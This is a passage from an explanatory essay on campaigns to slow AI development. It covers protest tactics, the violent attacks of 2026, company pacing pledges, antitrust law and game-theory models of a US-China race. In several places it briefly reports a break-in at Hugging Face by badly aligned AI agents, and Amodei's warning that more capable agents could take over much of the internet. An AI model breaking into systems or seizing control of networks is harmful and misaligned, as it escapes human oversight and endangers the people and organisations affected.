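Campaigns against particular AI systems have faced the same difficulty. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees objected to Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse, but the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 such disputes and found that victories were often partial or reversible. Campaigns tended to do better when they could trace a tangible harm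 to a particular system and when an alternative was available. In 2020, for example, British students forced the government to withdraw an algorithm that had lowered their exam grades, and teachers' grades were available to replace the algorithm's. The study covers only well-documented cases, so it can't show how often campaigns succeed.

Campaigners may also get credit for decisions that companies would have made anyway. In *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), Chappidi and Singh list outside resistance as one of many reasons organisations abandon AI systems, along with high costs, poor data and disappointing performance.

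### How many people a movement needs

Activists often say that no movement fails once 3.5% of the population takes part. The figure comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who compiled data with Maria Stephan on 323 violent and non-violent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. All of them sought to overthrow a government, drive out an occupier or win independence for a territory. Chenoweth noticed that every campaign that drew at least 3.5% of the population at its peak had succeeded.

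In 2020 Chenoweth reported two exceptions to the 3.5% rule in a larger set of data. An uprising in Brunei in 1962 and the protests in Bahrain that began in 2011 both drew more than 3.5% of the population and failed. Chenoweth also warned against treating the figure as a law. Few campaigns have reached it, and many succeeded with far fewer people. A movement that gets 3.5% of the population onto the streets probably also has the sympathy of many more who stay at home, and that wider support may be why it succeeds.

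The rule transfers poorly to AI because an AI company doesn't need the public's obedience, as a ruler does. A ruler depends on soldiers, police and officials to carry out orders. When a crowd is large enough to include their friends and relatives, some of them refuse, and the ruler loses power. To train a model, an AI company needs engineers, chips, electricity and money. A crowd of millions that included none of the company's engineers or suppliers would not interrupt its work unless the crowd persuaded the government to act.

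Changing a policy can also take far fewer people than toppling a government, though much larger protests can fail. The Central Park rally drew about 0.4% of Americans and did not produce a freeze. The German marches of March 2011 drew about 0.3% of the population and coincided with a complete success, while the protests against GM crops were much smaller still. In these cases, the number of marchers seems to have mattered less than whether someone who could stop the technology was ready to do so.

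In Britain, 3.5% of the population is about 2.4 million people. PauseAI's London rally on 21 November 2026 drew roughly 1,000 according to ETV Bharat, and hundreds according to another report.

### What disruption does for moderates

Small movements often turn to disruption because it gets attention that their numbers alone would not. Researchers call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank and have studied whether it helps or harms the moderates.

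Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) ran online experiments in which people read about animal rights or climate groups. Reading about a radical flank that used extreme tactics increased support for the moderate group, apparently because the moderates seemed more reasonable by comparison. A flank with extreme demands but ordinary tactics did not have this effect. Social Change Lab and its academic partners surveyed about 1,400 British adults before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. Support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, with the largest increase among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The change is small, and other news that week may have contributed to it.

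Disruption can still damage the group that does it. In other experiments by Feinberg, Willer and a colleague, people who read about protesters blocking a highway or destroying property felt they had less in common with the protesters and supported their movement less. The movement to stop AI development is so small that much of the public might not distinguish one group from another, so disruption by one group could also damage the others.

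Violent campaigns generally do worse than non-violent ones. In Chenoweth and Stephan's data, 53% of non-violent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones. Governments may provoke violence most often where peaceful protest had little chance anyway, which would exaggerate the gap. In his study of the American civil rights era, Omar Wasow found that non-violent protests by black activists won white voters over to the Democrats, while violent ones moved about 1.5% to 8% of white voters towards the Republicans in 1968. There are counterexamples, such as the Los Angeles riots of 1992, after which voters in the area became more willing to fund public schools.

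The destruction of GM crops is the strongest evidence that sabotage can work. Activists wrecked experimental fields, often secretly, and juries acquitted many of those who were caught. Extra security for one British trial cost £180,000. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, but the moratorium probably explains much of the fall, since a company has little reason to test a crop it can't sell. The activists also had a sympathetic public and damaged plants that no government considered vital. American officials regard data centres as strategic assets and would respond to sabotage far more harshly.

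### Hunger strikes and blockades

Protesters against AI have mostly used mild disruption. Members of the American group Stop AI have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. Pull the Plug, which has about 300 members, interrupts industry events. In September 2026 one of its activists climbed onto a chair at a London conference and gave a speech that received 153,000 likes on Instagram, Formosa Deportiva reports. On its *About Us* page, the group calls itself non-violent and says it is not against AI, only against large companies' control over it. Other AI campaigns have rejected even this kind of direct action.

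The hunger strikes of September 2025 were more extreme but inconvenienced nobody except the strikers. Hunger strikes have put the most pressure on governments when the strikers were prisoners, as the British suffragettes were, because the authorities were responsible for keeping them alive. Google DeepMind had no such responsibility for Michaël Trazzi and could ignore him. He asked only that the company say it would stop developing frontier models if its competitors did. A year later, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all endorsed some kind of slowdown, according to Homeland Security Newswire. There is no sign that the strikes contributed to this, and the security incidents of that summer are a much more likely cause.

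If the research on radical flanks applies, a group like Pull the Plug may make PauseAI look more respectable to politicians. The benefit probably depends on people being able to tell the groups apart, and it would disappear quickly if someone got hurt.

### The violence of 2026

Two attacks in April 2026 came close to killing people. Early on 6 April someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor, while he and his eight-year-old son slept inside. The attacker left a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS". Gibson had supported a $500 million data centre in his district, and a city commission had approved the rezoning for it five days earlier. The police had arrested nobody by September, according to Scripps News' *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*.

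On 10 April someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and set fire to a gate. Nobody was injured. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan at OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that he was carrying a document about "our impending extinction" and had told security staff that he had come to burn down the building and kill anyone inside. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and other crimes, according to *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (Bloomberg, 2026). He has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

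The Decoder's *Molotov suspect who attacked Sam Altman's home* (2026) calls the suspect a likely follower of PauseAI. PauseAI says he had no role in the group, but had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages there. None explicitly called for violence. When he wrote in December that it was "time to actually act", a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned.

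Threats are much more common than attacks. World Journal's *反對數據中心抗議行動升溫 暴力恐嚇與官員死亡威脅頻傳* describes a CNN investigation that drew on more than 100 police reports and found dozens of threats over data centres, very few of which led to violence. Many of the threats were made to people who had done nothing to provoke them. In Tyrone Township, Michigan, callers told officials they should be dismembered for selling out to developers, although the township had no data centre planned and had already adopted a moratorium.

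In *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026), Riley McCabe of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, asks whether the two attacks mark the start of something larger. According to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026), he counts both as terrorism but found no link between the attackers and no organised campaign. Only one of the attacks seems to have been related to concerns about extinction.

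### Why believers reject force

Most people who believe AI is dangerous think that bombing data centres would make people less safe, so the charge that they would be doing it if they were sincere rests on an assumption they reject. Companies would rebuild, and other sites would keep running in the meantime. Yudkowsky has long argued that private violence cannot stop AI because only an international agreement can.

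Violence would also make such an agreement less likely. A campaign that politicians associated with firebombs would lose its meetings with them and its sympathisers inside the AI companies. To use invented numbers, suppose a treaty would cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, and an attack lowered the chance of getting the treaty by one point. The attack would then raise the risk by a tenth of a point, or eight million deaths on average. Someone who takes the danger seriously therefore has more reason than most people to worry about a backlash.

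Most believers also think it is wrong to kill people, and few are certain enough of their predictions to set that principle aside, even if they thought killing might help. People don't usually treat restraint as proof of insincerity in other cases. Many opponents of abortion regard it as the killing of children, and almost none of them have attacked a clinic. Millions of people feared nuclear war in the 1980s, and most of their protests were peaceful.

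Yudkowsky wrote in TIME in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and critics sometimes reply that he has therefore endorsed force himself. He was describing how states might enforce a treaty as a last resort, much as they enforce other laws and agreements. One can reasonably object that such a strike might start a war, but he was not asking individuals to attack buildings or people.

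After the attack on Altman's home, the Future of Life Institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, said that violence and intimidation had no place in the debate. The suspect had allegedly written that if he was going to advocate killing, he had to lead by example and show that he was "fully sincere". He seems to have accepted the same test of sincerity as people who mock believers for staying peaceful. McCabe thinks the danger of terrorism will grow if more opponents conclude that protests and elections can't stop AI, which gives the authorities a reason to protect peaceful opposition as well as the people it criticises.

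## What is gained when only some companies slow down

Campaigners are more likely to win over one or two AI companies than all of them at once. Partial participation, in which only some companies, people or countries halt or slow down, could achieve most of what a full halt would, or almost nothing. Much depends on how the participants' efforts combine.

### Three kinds of collective good

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that collective goods differ in how people's contributions combine. Scott Barrett, another economist, applied the idea to problems between countries in *Why Cooperate?* (2007).

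Some goods depend on everyone's total effort. Every tonne of carbon dioxide that a country avoids emitting reduces global warming by roughly the same amount, so a climate agreement that only half the world's emitters keep is still worth having.

Other goods are only as strong as their weakest link. Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each resident builds the sea wall on his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so a resident gains nothing by building his section higher than his neighbour's. Eradicating smallpox was similar, because the disease remained a danger to every country until health workers had eliminated it from the last one, Somalia, in 1977.

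A third kind of good has a threshold. Measles stops spreading in a town once about 95% of people are immune, and beyond that level one more vaccination makes little difference.

Safety from AI could be any of these. Suppose five companies will each build a superintelligence, and each has a separate 4% chance of killing everyone. The total risk is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%. Each company that stops lowers the risk by between three and four percentage points, so safety in this case is a total-effort good. If four companies stopped, the risk would fall to 4%.

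If each superintelligence instead has a 90% chance of killing everyone, the total risk is 99.999%, and four companies stopping would cut it only to 90%. Increasing the danger from each system has made safety a weakest-link good. This helps explain why people who worry about AI disagree about partial measures. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence means close to certain death, so they want a treaty that binds everyone. Someone who thinks careful companies can make the risk small has more reason to value one company's restraint.

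The sum assumes that the five risks are independent. If the companies use similar methods, their systems will tend to be safe or dangerous together, so stopping four of them gains less.

If safety depends on how much time researchers have, a delay helps only if it is long enough. Suppose they need one more year to learn how to control a superintelligence. A two-month delay would then achieve nothing, but a 14-month delay would be enough. Nobody knows how long they need, so even a short delay has some value. If the time needed is equally likely to be anything from zero to two years, each month of delay has about a 4% chance of being the one that makes the difference.

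### What a lead is worth

The delay that partial participation can produce depends on who is ahead. Suppose company A would build a superintelligence in 12 months, and company B is two months behind it and company C eight months behind it.

| Who stops | First superintelligence | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 12 | None |
| B or C, or both | Month 12 | None |
| A | Month 14 | 2 months |
| A and C | Month 14 | 2 months |
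| A and B | Month 20 | 8 months |

B's participation adds six months of delay if A also stops, and none if A doesn't. If A alone pauses temporarily, the frontier is delayed by the length of the pause or by A's lead over B, whichever is shorter. A six-week pause therefore delays it by six weeks, while a one-year pause delays it by only two months, because B then overtakes A.

These delays are upper limits only if B and C carry on at the same speed. They might slow down, because following is easier than leading. A follower can copy methods that already work and train its models on the leader's outputs. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares this to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely.

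Suppose B would work at three-quarters of its usual speed with nobody to follow. It would take two months to reach the point where A stopped, then 16 months to cover what A would have covered in 12. Superintelligence would be delayed by six months instead of two. If A and B both stopped and C slowed down in the same way, the delay would be 12 months instead of eight. C would probably slow down more than B, since B is only two months behind A and must already be doing most of its own research.

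However, a company that stops loses staff and customers, and some of them will go to its nearest rival. If this made B 10% faster, B would finish in 12.7 months, and A's decision to stop would have gained about three weeks.

A company that stops may also lose influence, which is one reason Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives for staying at the frontier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that other companies copy good safety practices, and that the leading company can do the most to raise their standards. A safety technique that one company invents and publishes can protect everyone, an example of what Hirshleifer called a "best-shot" good, where only the best contribution counts.

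Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that a company doesn't have to lead for others to copy it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi argues that if a company in second place can also set an example, Anthropic has less reason to compete for first. He also thinks the safety standards Anthropic wants others to copy are far too low.

### The calls for pacing

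The employees' petition of July 2026 was the first large sign that people at rival companies wanted to slow down together. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the signatories worked at nearly a dozen firms and included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence laboratory. The petition asked only for help in developing the tools for pacing, so it committed nobody to slow down. Gold reports that John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and later started the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that the letter helped to create common knowledge, and that he wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

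Amodei went further on 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement) and progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. He also thought that a group of AI agents as badly aligned as those that broke into Hugging Face, but more capable, might take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

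Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei said a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

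Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also supported Amodei, but said research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead hold back new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would slow only releases. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a version of the idea within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, backed evaluators and "deliberate pacing", but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of companies.

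Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, arguing that companies already have strong reasons to make their products safe. According to The Indian Express, he said Meta had delayed its own Muse agent without demanding that anyone else do the same. His argument is reasonable for faulty products, because they lose customers. It is weaker for a small chance of killing everyone, because most of the people who would die are not Meta's customers, and no one would survive to switch to a competitor.

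On 29 September Zuckerberg, Amodei, Musk and the heads or representatives of Google, OpenAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord. They promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, and agreed to meet regularly to set standards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord did not limit the pace of AI development.

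### Pauses and releases

OpenAI had already slowed some of its work. After the Hugging Face break-in, it postponed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* that it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". It doesn't say how long the pause lasted.

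Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. Dozens of technical staff had switched from improving the models' abilities to working on safety and security, and more than 100 others were to follow. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

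WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead their Chinese rivals by more than six to 12 months. Those gaps are close to the ones in the example. The pause may have delayed the frontier by up to six weeks if Anthropic was at least that far ahead of everyone else, but it delayed only Anthropic if a rival was level with it. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did a year ago, so six weeks of progress today may equal about three months at the old rate.

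Anthropic also promised not to use any new frontier model for research on more capable models until 14 days after training it, with an exception for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. He compares the rule to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

The wait sets research back by less than its full length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model makes researchers 20% faster, 14 days of work with the old one equals about 11.7 days with the new one, so a 14-day wait sets them back little more than two days. With a 90-day wait, they would lose 15 days. But the rule would matter much more if recursive self-improvement took off. A model that could build a better successor in a week could not be used for this until 60 to 90 days had passed, and people would have that time to study it. The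 rule does very little to slow AI today, but it might be a good precaution against runaway progress, which a construction freeze would do little to stop.

A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Before going past each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards, starting with proof that people could still monitor what its models were doing. They suggested measuring ability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Pachocki has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies.

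Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* reports that Chinese companies released 16 models in a single month. Anthropic waited, but it also released new models on 22 September and 9 November. These release dates show that companies kept competing for customers, but not how fast each was training its next models, because a company can release finished models while it delays the next one.

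Outsiders can hardly check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Embedded evaluators are supposed to solve this problem, but thezvi complains that the companies have so far not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about the company's pace.

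OpenAI says it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. A company that can't tell whether others have slowed down has less reason to do so itself.

### Why a company might want to slow down

The kindest explanation is that the companies' leaders mean what they say. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, thinks Amodei is mostly honest, and points out that he called for regulation long before he had any power to bring it about. Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face and most of the public alarm. Amodei later said the delay had probably erased much of the company's lead of several months. But Mythos was unusually good at finding ways into other people's software, so a company that cared only about its reputation and legal bills might also have held it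 back.

Others suspect that Anthropic wants rules that keep competitors out. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to accept that Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he asked everyone to slow down. A rule that delays every company by the same amount leaves the leader in front. Complying with rules can also cost more than a small company can afford. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

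The best evidence for this suspicion is a draft bill that Anthropic promoted in Congress, which leaked in October. Tech Trenches reports that the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to stop a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state safety laws. In November, Amodei argued that states should be free to go further than Congress in most areas. His public proposal would restrain Anthropic considerably more than the bill it promoted privately.

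Investors can't have thought the delay would be very costly. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, 11 days after they began trading. Some of the rise probably came from index funds that had to buy the shares because an important stock index was adding the company that day.

Public pressure could also explain much of what happened. The petition came days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and Amodei's first essay came days after Coxon's post. This timing is weak evidence, because the break-in alarmed the people running the companies as well as the public. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge suggests that companies may also have been cautious because they were about to ask investors for money, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*.

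These motives can easily coexist. Amodei may believe in the danger, benefit from the rules he proposes and have chosen his moment because people were listening. Motives matter to campaigners because a company that slowed down under pressure will speed up again when public attention moves on. Even a sincere company may speed up if its rivals don't slow down too. Amodei himself wrote that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves.

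### The antitrust problem

In the example, A and B gain eight months by stopping together, and A gains two by stopping alone. But American law makes it risky for them to agree to stop. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts treat a bare agreement to limit output as illegal whatever its purpose. If the limit is part of a legitimate joint project, courts weigh its benefits against the harm to competition. A plan to fund safety research together, with each company setting its own timetable, is therefore much safer legally than a promise to slow down together, but less likely to slow development.

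Companies that cooperate with good intentions may still break competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price, rejecting its defence that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In Europe, carmakers that had worked together on cleaner engines paid about $1 billion in fines because they had also agreed not to do better than the law required. A joint safety standard can likewise keep companies from doing more than the minimum it sets.

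Some experts think pacing could be legal. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output and so promotes competition. No court has tested this argument, but a new lawsuit may soon do so. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that on 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division over an alleged agreement to slow down. The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some discussions would need a waiver of antitrust law. Two days later Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and OpenAI then confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

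The lawsuit is also awkward for protesters. In July the marchers in San Francisco asked each company to promise to pause if the others did. The plaintiffs describe Amodei's essay and Altman's reply in much the same terms, as an offer and an acceptance, and say this makes the agreement illegal.

Congress could exempt safety agreements, and the companies have asked it to. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the companies from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and argue that companies can hold safety talks without an exemption. That may be true of talks about testing methods, but it is much less clear for an agreement on the pace of development.

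A law ordering every frontier company to slow down would avoid the problem, because the companies would not need to agree with one another. It would also bind Zuckerberg. Until Congress passes such a law, each company can safely slow down by itself, but that kind of partial participation achieves the least.

### Whether staff can slow a company

Employees can stop working on frontier AI without their company's agreement, but one resignation barely slows a company with hundreds of researchers and many more applicants. The people most likely to resign over the danger are often the ones working on safety, so their leaving may make the company less careful without slowing it much.

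AI agents may weaken the effect further. At OpenAI's August rate of 3.1 agent days for every day of human work, people supply about 24% of the total. If a tenth of the staff left and their colleagues took over their agents, the company would lose about 2.4% of its research labour, or 10% if the agents were useless without the people who had left. The loss could be even higher if those leaving were senior researchers, because people still choose what to work on.

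Refusing a job offer can influence a company beyond the loss of one hire. Amodei says many people have joined Anthropic because of a particular safety practice. He asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing it from a few candidates. The story favors his own company, but it is plausible because frontier companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. So far the method has spread safety practices, but there is no sign that it has persuaded a company to train its models more slowly.

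Staff have far more power when they act together. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. The board reinstated him within days. Those employees had other jobs waiting and wanted the company to carry on as before, whereas people who refuse to build frontier AI anywhere would give up some of the best-paid work in the world.

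Employees have one legal advantage over their employers, because American antitrust law largely exempts trade unions. A union with members at several frontier companies might be able to call a strike for a joint slowdown that the companies won't agree among themselves for fear of breaking antitrust law. A court could still decide that a strike over the pace of AI research is not a labour dispute and so is not exempt.

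## Whether it is enough for some countries to stop

Congress could order every American frontier AI company to slow down at once, but the order would not apply to Alibaba or DeepSeek. Many politicians think this is reason enough not to halt, because a halt that left China free to continue would give up America's lead and might not make anyone safer.

### The case against stopping alone

People who hold this view expect the first superintelligence to give its owner military dominance over every other country. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has compared the advantage to that of nuclear weapons. They also expect China to build one whatever the United States does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, quote the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The institute answered the October 2025 call for a prohibition by noting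 that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. It concluded that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, also agrees with Trump that winning the race is what counts.

On this view, stopping alone is a mistake whether or not superintelligence can be controlled. If it can't be controlled, a Chinese superintelligence will kill Americans a few months later than an American one would have. If it can, the Chinese Communist Party will control it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent adds that Chinese models already carry out cyberattacks, and that the best defence is for American companies to stay ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

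Some people who want to slow AI development also worry about China taking the lead. Dario Amodei wrote in September that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026). The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would not accept a slowdown that let China overtake the United States and its allies.

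The argument is strong against a long halt by one country, because others would eventually catch up, but much weaker against slowing down. According to ChinaTalk, the United States could slow down by itself and probably stay ahead. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, and the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimates that this alone should put them 13 months ahead. Sixteen is four doublings, so each halving of American compute would shorten that lead by about three months. Delaying releases might shorten it even less. If American companies kept finished models to themselves for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from them.

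Parrack (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* He estimates that America has about nine times as much compute as China in total, and that a leading American company has 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. On those figures, the American company could give up about 70% of its research compute before the Chinese company matched its speed. Parrack also thinks pacing might add little delay overall, because accidents slow companies down anyway. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months.

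These estimates assume that China's companies keep working separately. If four of equal size pooled their chips, they would have more than an American rival with 3.5 times as many as each of them. Parrack also warns that the American lead is worth little if spies can copy a model's weights overnight, though he sees this as a reason to slow down and improve security. The estimates support pacing without China's participation, but they don't show that the United States could safely stop without it.

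### A model of two rival states

Roussel and colleagues ask when stopping AI development would serve a state's interests. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, but the group's model allows for cases where stopping serves a state's interests and cases where it doesn't.

Two states each choose to race or to pause. One of them wins, and if the winner loses control of its superintelligence, both suffer. The model has five variables:

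- The capability gap (Δ) is how far the leader is ahead.
- The winner's advantage (W) runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and seeing the rival win safely is worth 1 − W.
- The cost of losing control (C) is measured against a safe win, so if C is 3, losing control is three times as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty (σ) determines how far luck can outweigh a lead.
- The safety level (s) is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, which means that a racing winner has a 15% chance of losing control.

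Racing is riskier but faster. The speed gained is B = (1 − s)/σ. If P is the chance that the rival would win when both states make the same choice, a state should pause alongside a pausing rival when

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1

and should pause even if its rival races when

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × P − 1

For equal rivals P is 0.5. Suppose the winner takes everything (W = 1) and luck plays a small part (σ = 0.1). B is then 1.5, and the two thresholds are

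1/0.15 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 1.6

0.85/0.15 × 3.48 × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 8.9

Stopping together is therefore stable if both states think losing control is at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Stopping alone is worthwhile only if they think losing control is at least about 8.9 times as bad. The table gives a state's average payoff at three values of C.

| This state | Its rival | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
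|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Races | Pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| Pauses | Races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Races | Races | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would gain if both paused. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Roussel and colleagues call the resulting race "Preemption". When C is 3, each state wants to do whatever the other does. Both would prefer a joint pause, but neither wants to pause alone, so Roussel and colleagues call this world "Trust". When C is 10, each state pauses whatever the other does, which they call "Safe Harmony".

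Their fourth world, "Subversion", arises only when the rivals are unequal. If the leader would win 88% of evenly fought races, it should pause on its own once C passes about 1.4, but the follower should keep racing until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader stops and the follower tries to overtake it, which is what critics of an American halt expect.

In the model, a government that takes the danger more seriously needs less trust in its rival before it pauses, so campaigners have a reason to spread belief in the danger even if they can't reach Safe Harmony. At a C of 2, a government should pause only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival will too. That threshold falls to 48% at a C of 3 and 20% at a C of 5. Inspections might therefore reassure a frightened government enough for it to pause, even if they could never do so for a mildly worried one.

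But both governments have to be frightened. Suppose American voters raised their government's C to 5 while China's stayed at 1. China would race whatever the United States did, and the United States, knowing this, would still do better to race.

Agreements to share the benefits could also help. If the two states promised to share enough to lower W to 0.7, the thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, because losing the race would be less bad.

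Roussel and colleagues think governments see more danger than they used to. They cite opinion polls, experts' statements from 2023, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and President Biden's order on AI safety. This evidence is thin, because Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office and a declaration of concern doesn't show how much a government would give up.

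### What the model leaves out

In the model, a state that pauses keeps developing AI, but slowly and safely, so it can still win. It wins 18% of the time against an equal rival that races. A pause in this sense is therefore closer to a slowdown than to a halt.

The result changes if states actually halt. Suppose a state that stops can't win, and that if both stop, each values the present balance of power at 0.5. Racing against a halted rival is worth 0.85 − 0.15C, so once C reaches about 2.3, neither state gains by breaking a joint halt. In this model, stopping alone never benefits a state, however high C is, because the rival still builds a superintelligence with the same 15% risk. Halting alone might help if it slowed the rival down, as ChinaTalk predicts, and if researchers used the extra time well.

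The 15% risk estimate also matters. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, but a government may believe the risk is 1%. If it also thought that racing brought the same gain in speed, it would join a pause only if C were about 38. Campaigners therefore need to persuade governments both that loss of control is likely and that it would be terrible.

The model has two players and one round. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more countries would leave less room for a moratorium. More rounds could help, because a state could pause for a month, see whether its rival did the same, and then decide about the next month. That works only as long as a state can't win the race by cheating for a month. The model also treats each government as a single decision-maker, which leaves out elections. A president may race because the benefits arrive before the next election, even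 if the country would be better off pausing.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) also conclude that the problem is trust. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring decisive military power. A nuclear-armed rival that saw the United States about to get it would then expect to lose its ability to deter an attack, so it might strike data centres or chip factories first. A system that could defeat a superpower's army would also be extremely dangerous if no one could control it, and its owners could become too powerful at home for courts or voters to restrain. If AI improved armies only gradually, rivals could keep up and there would be much less to win.

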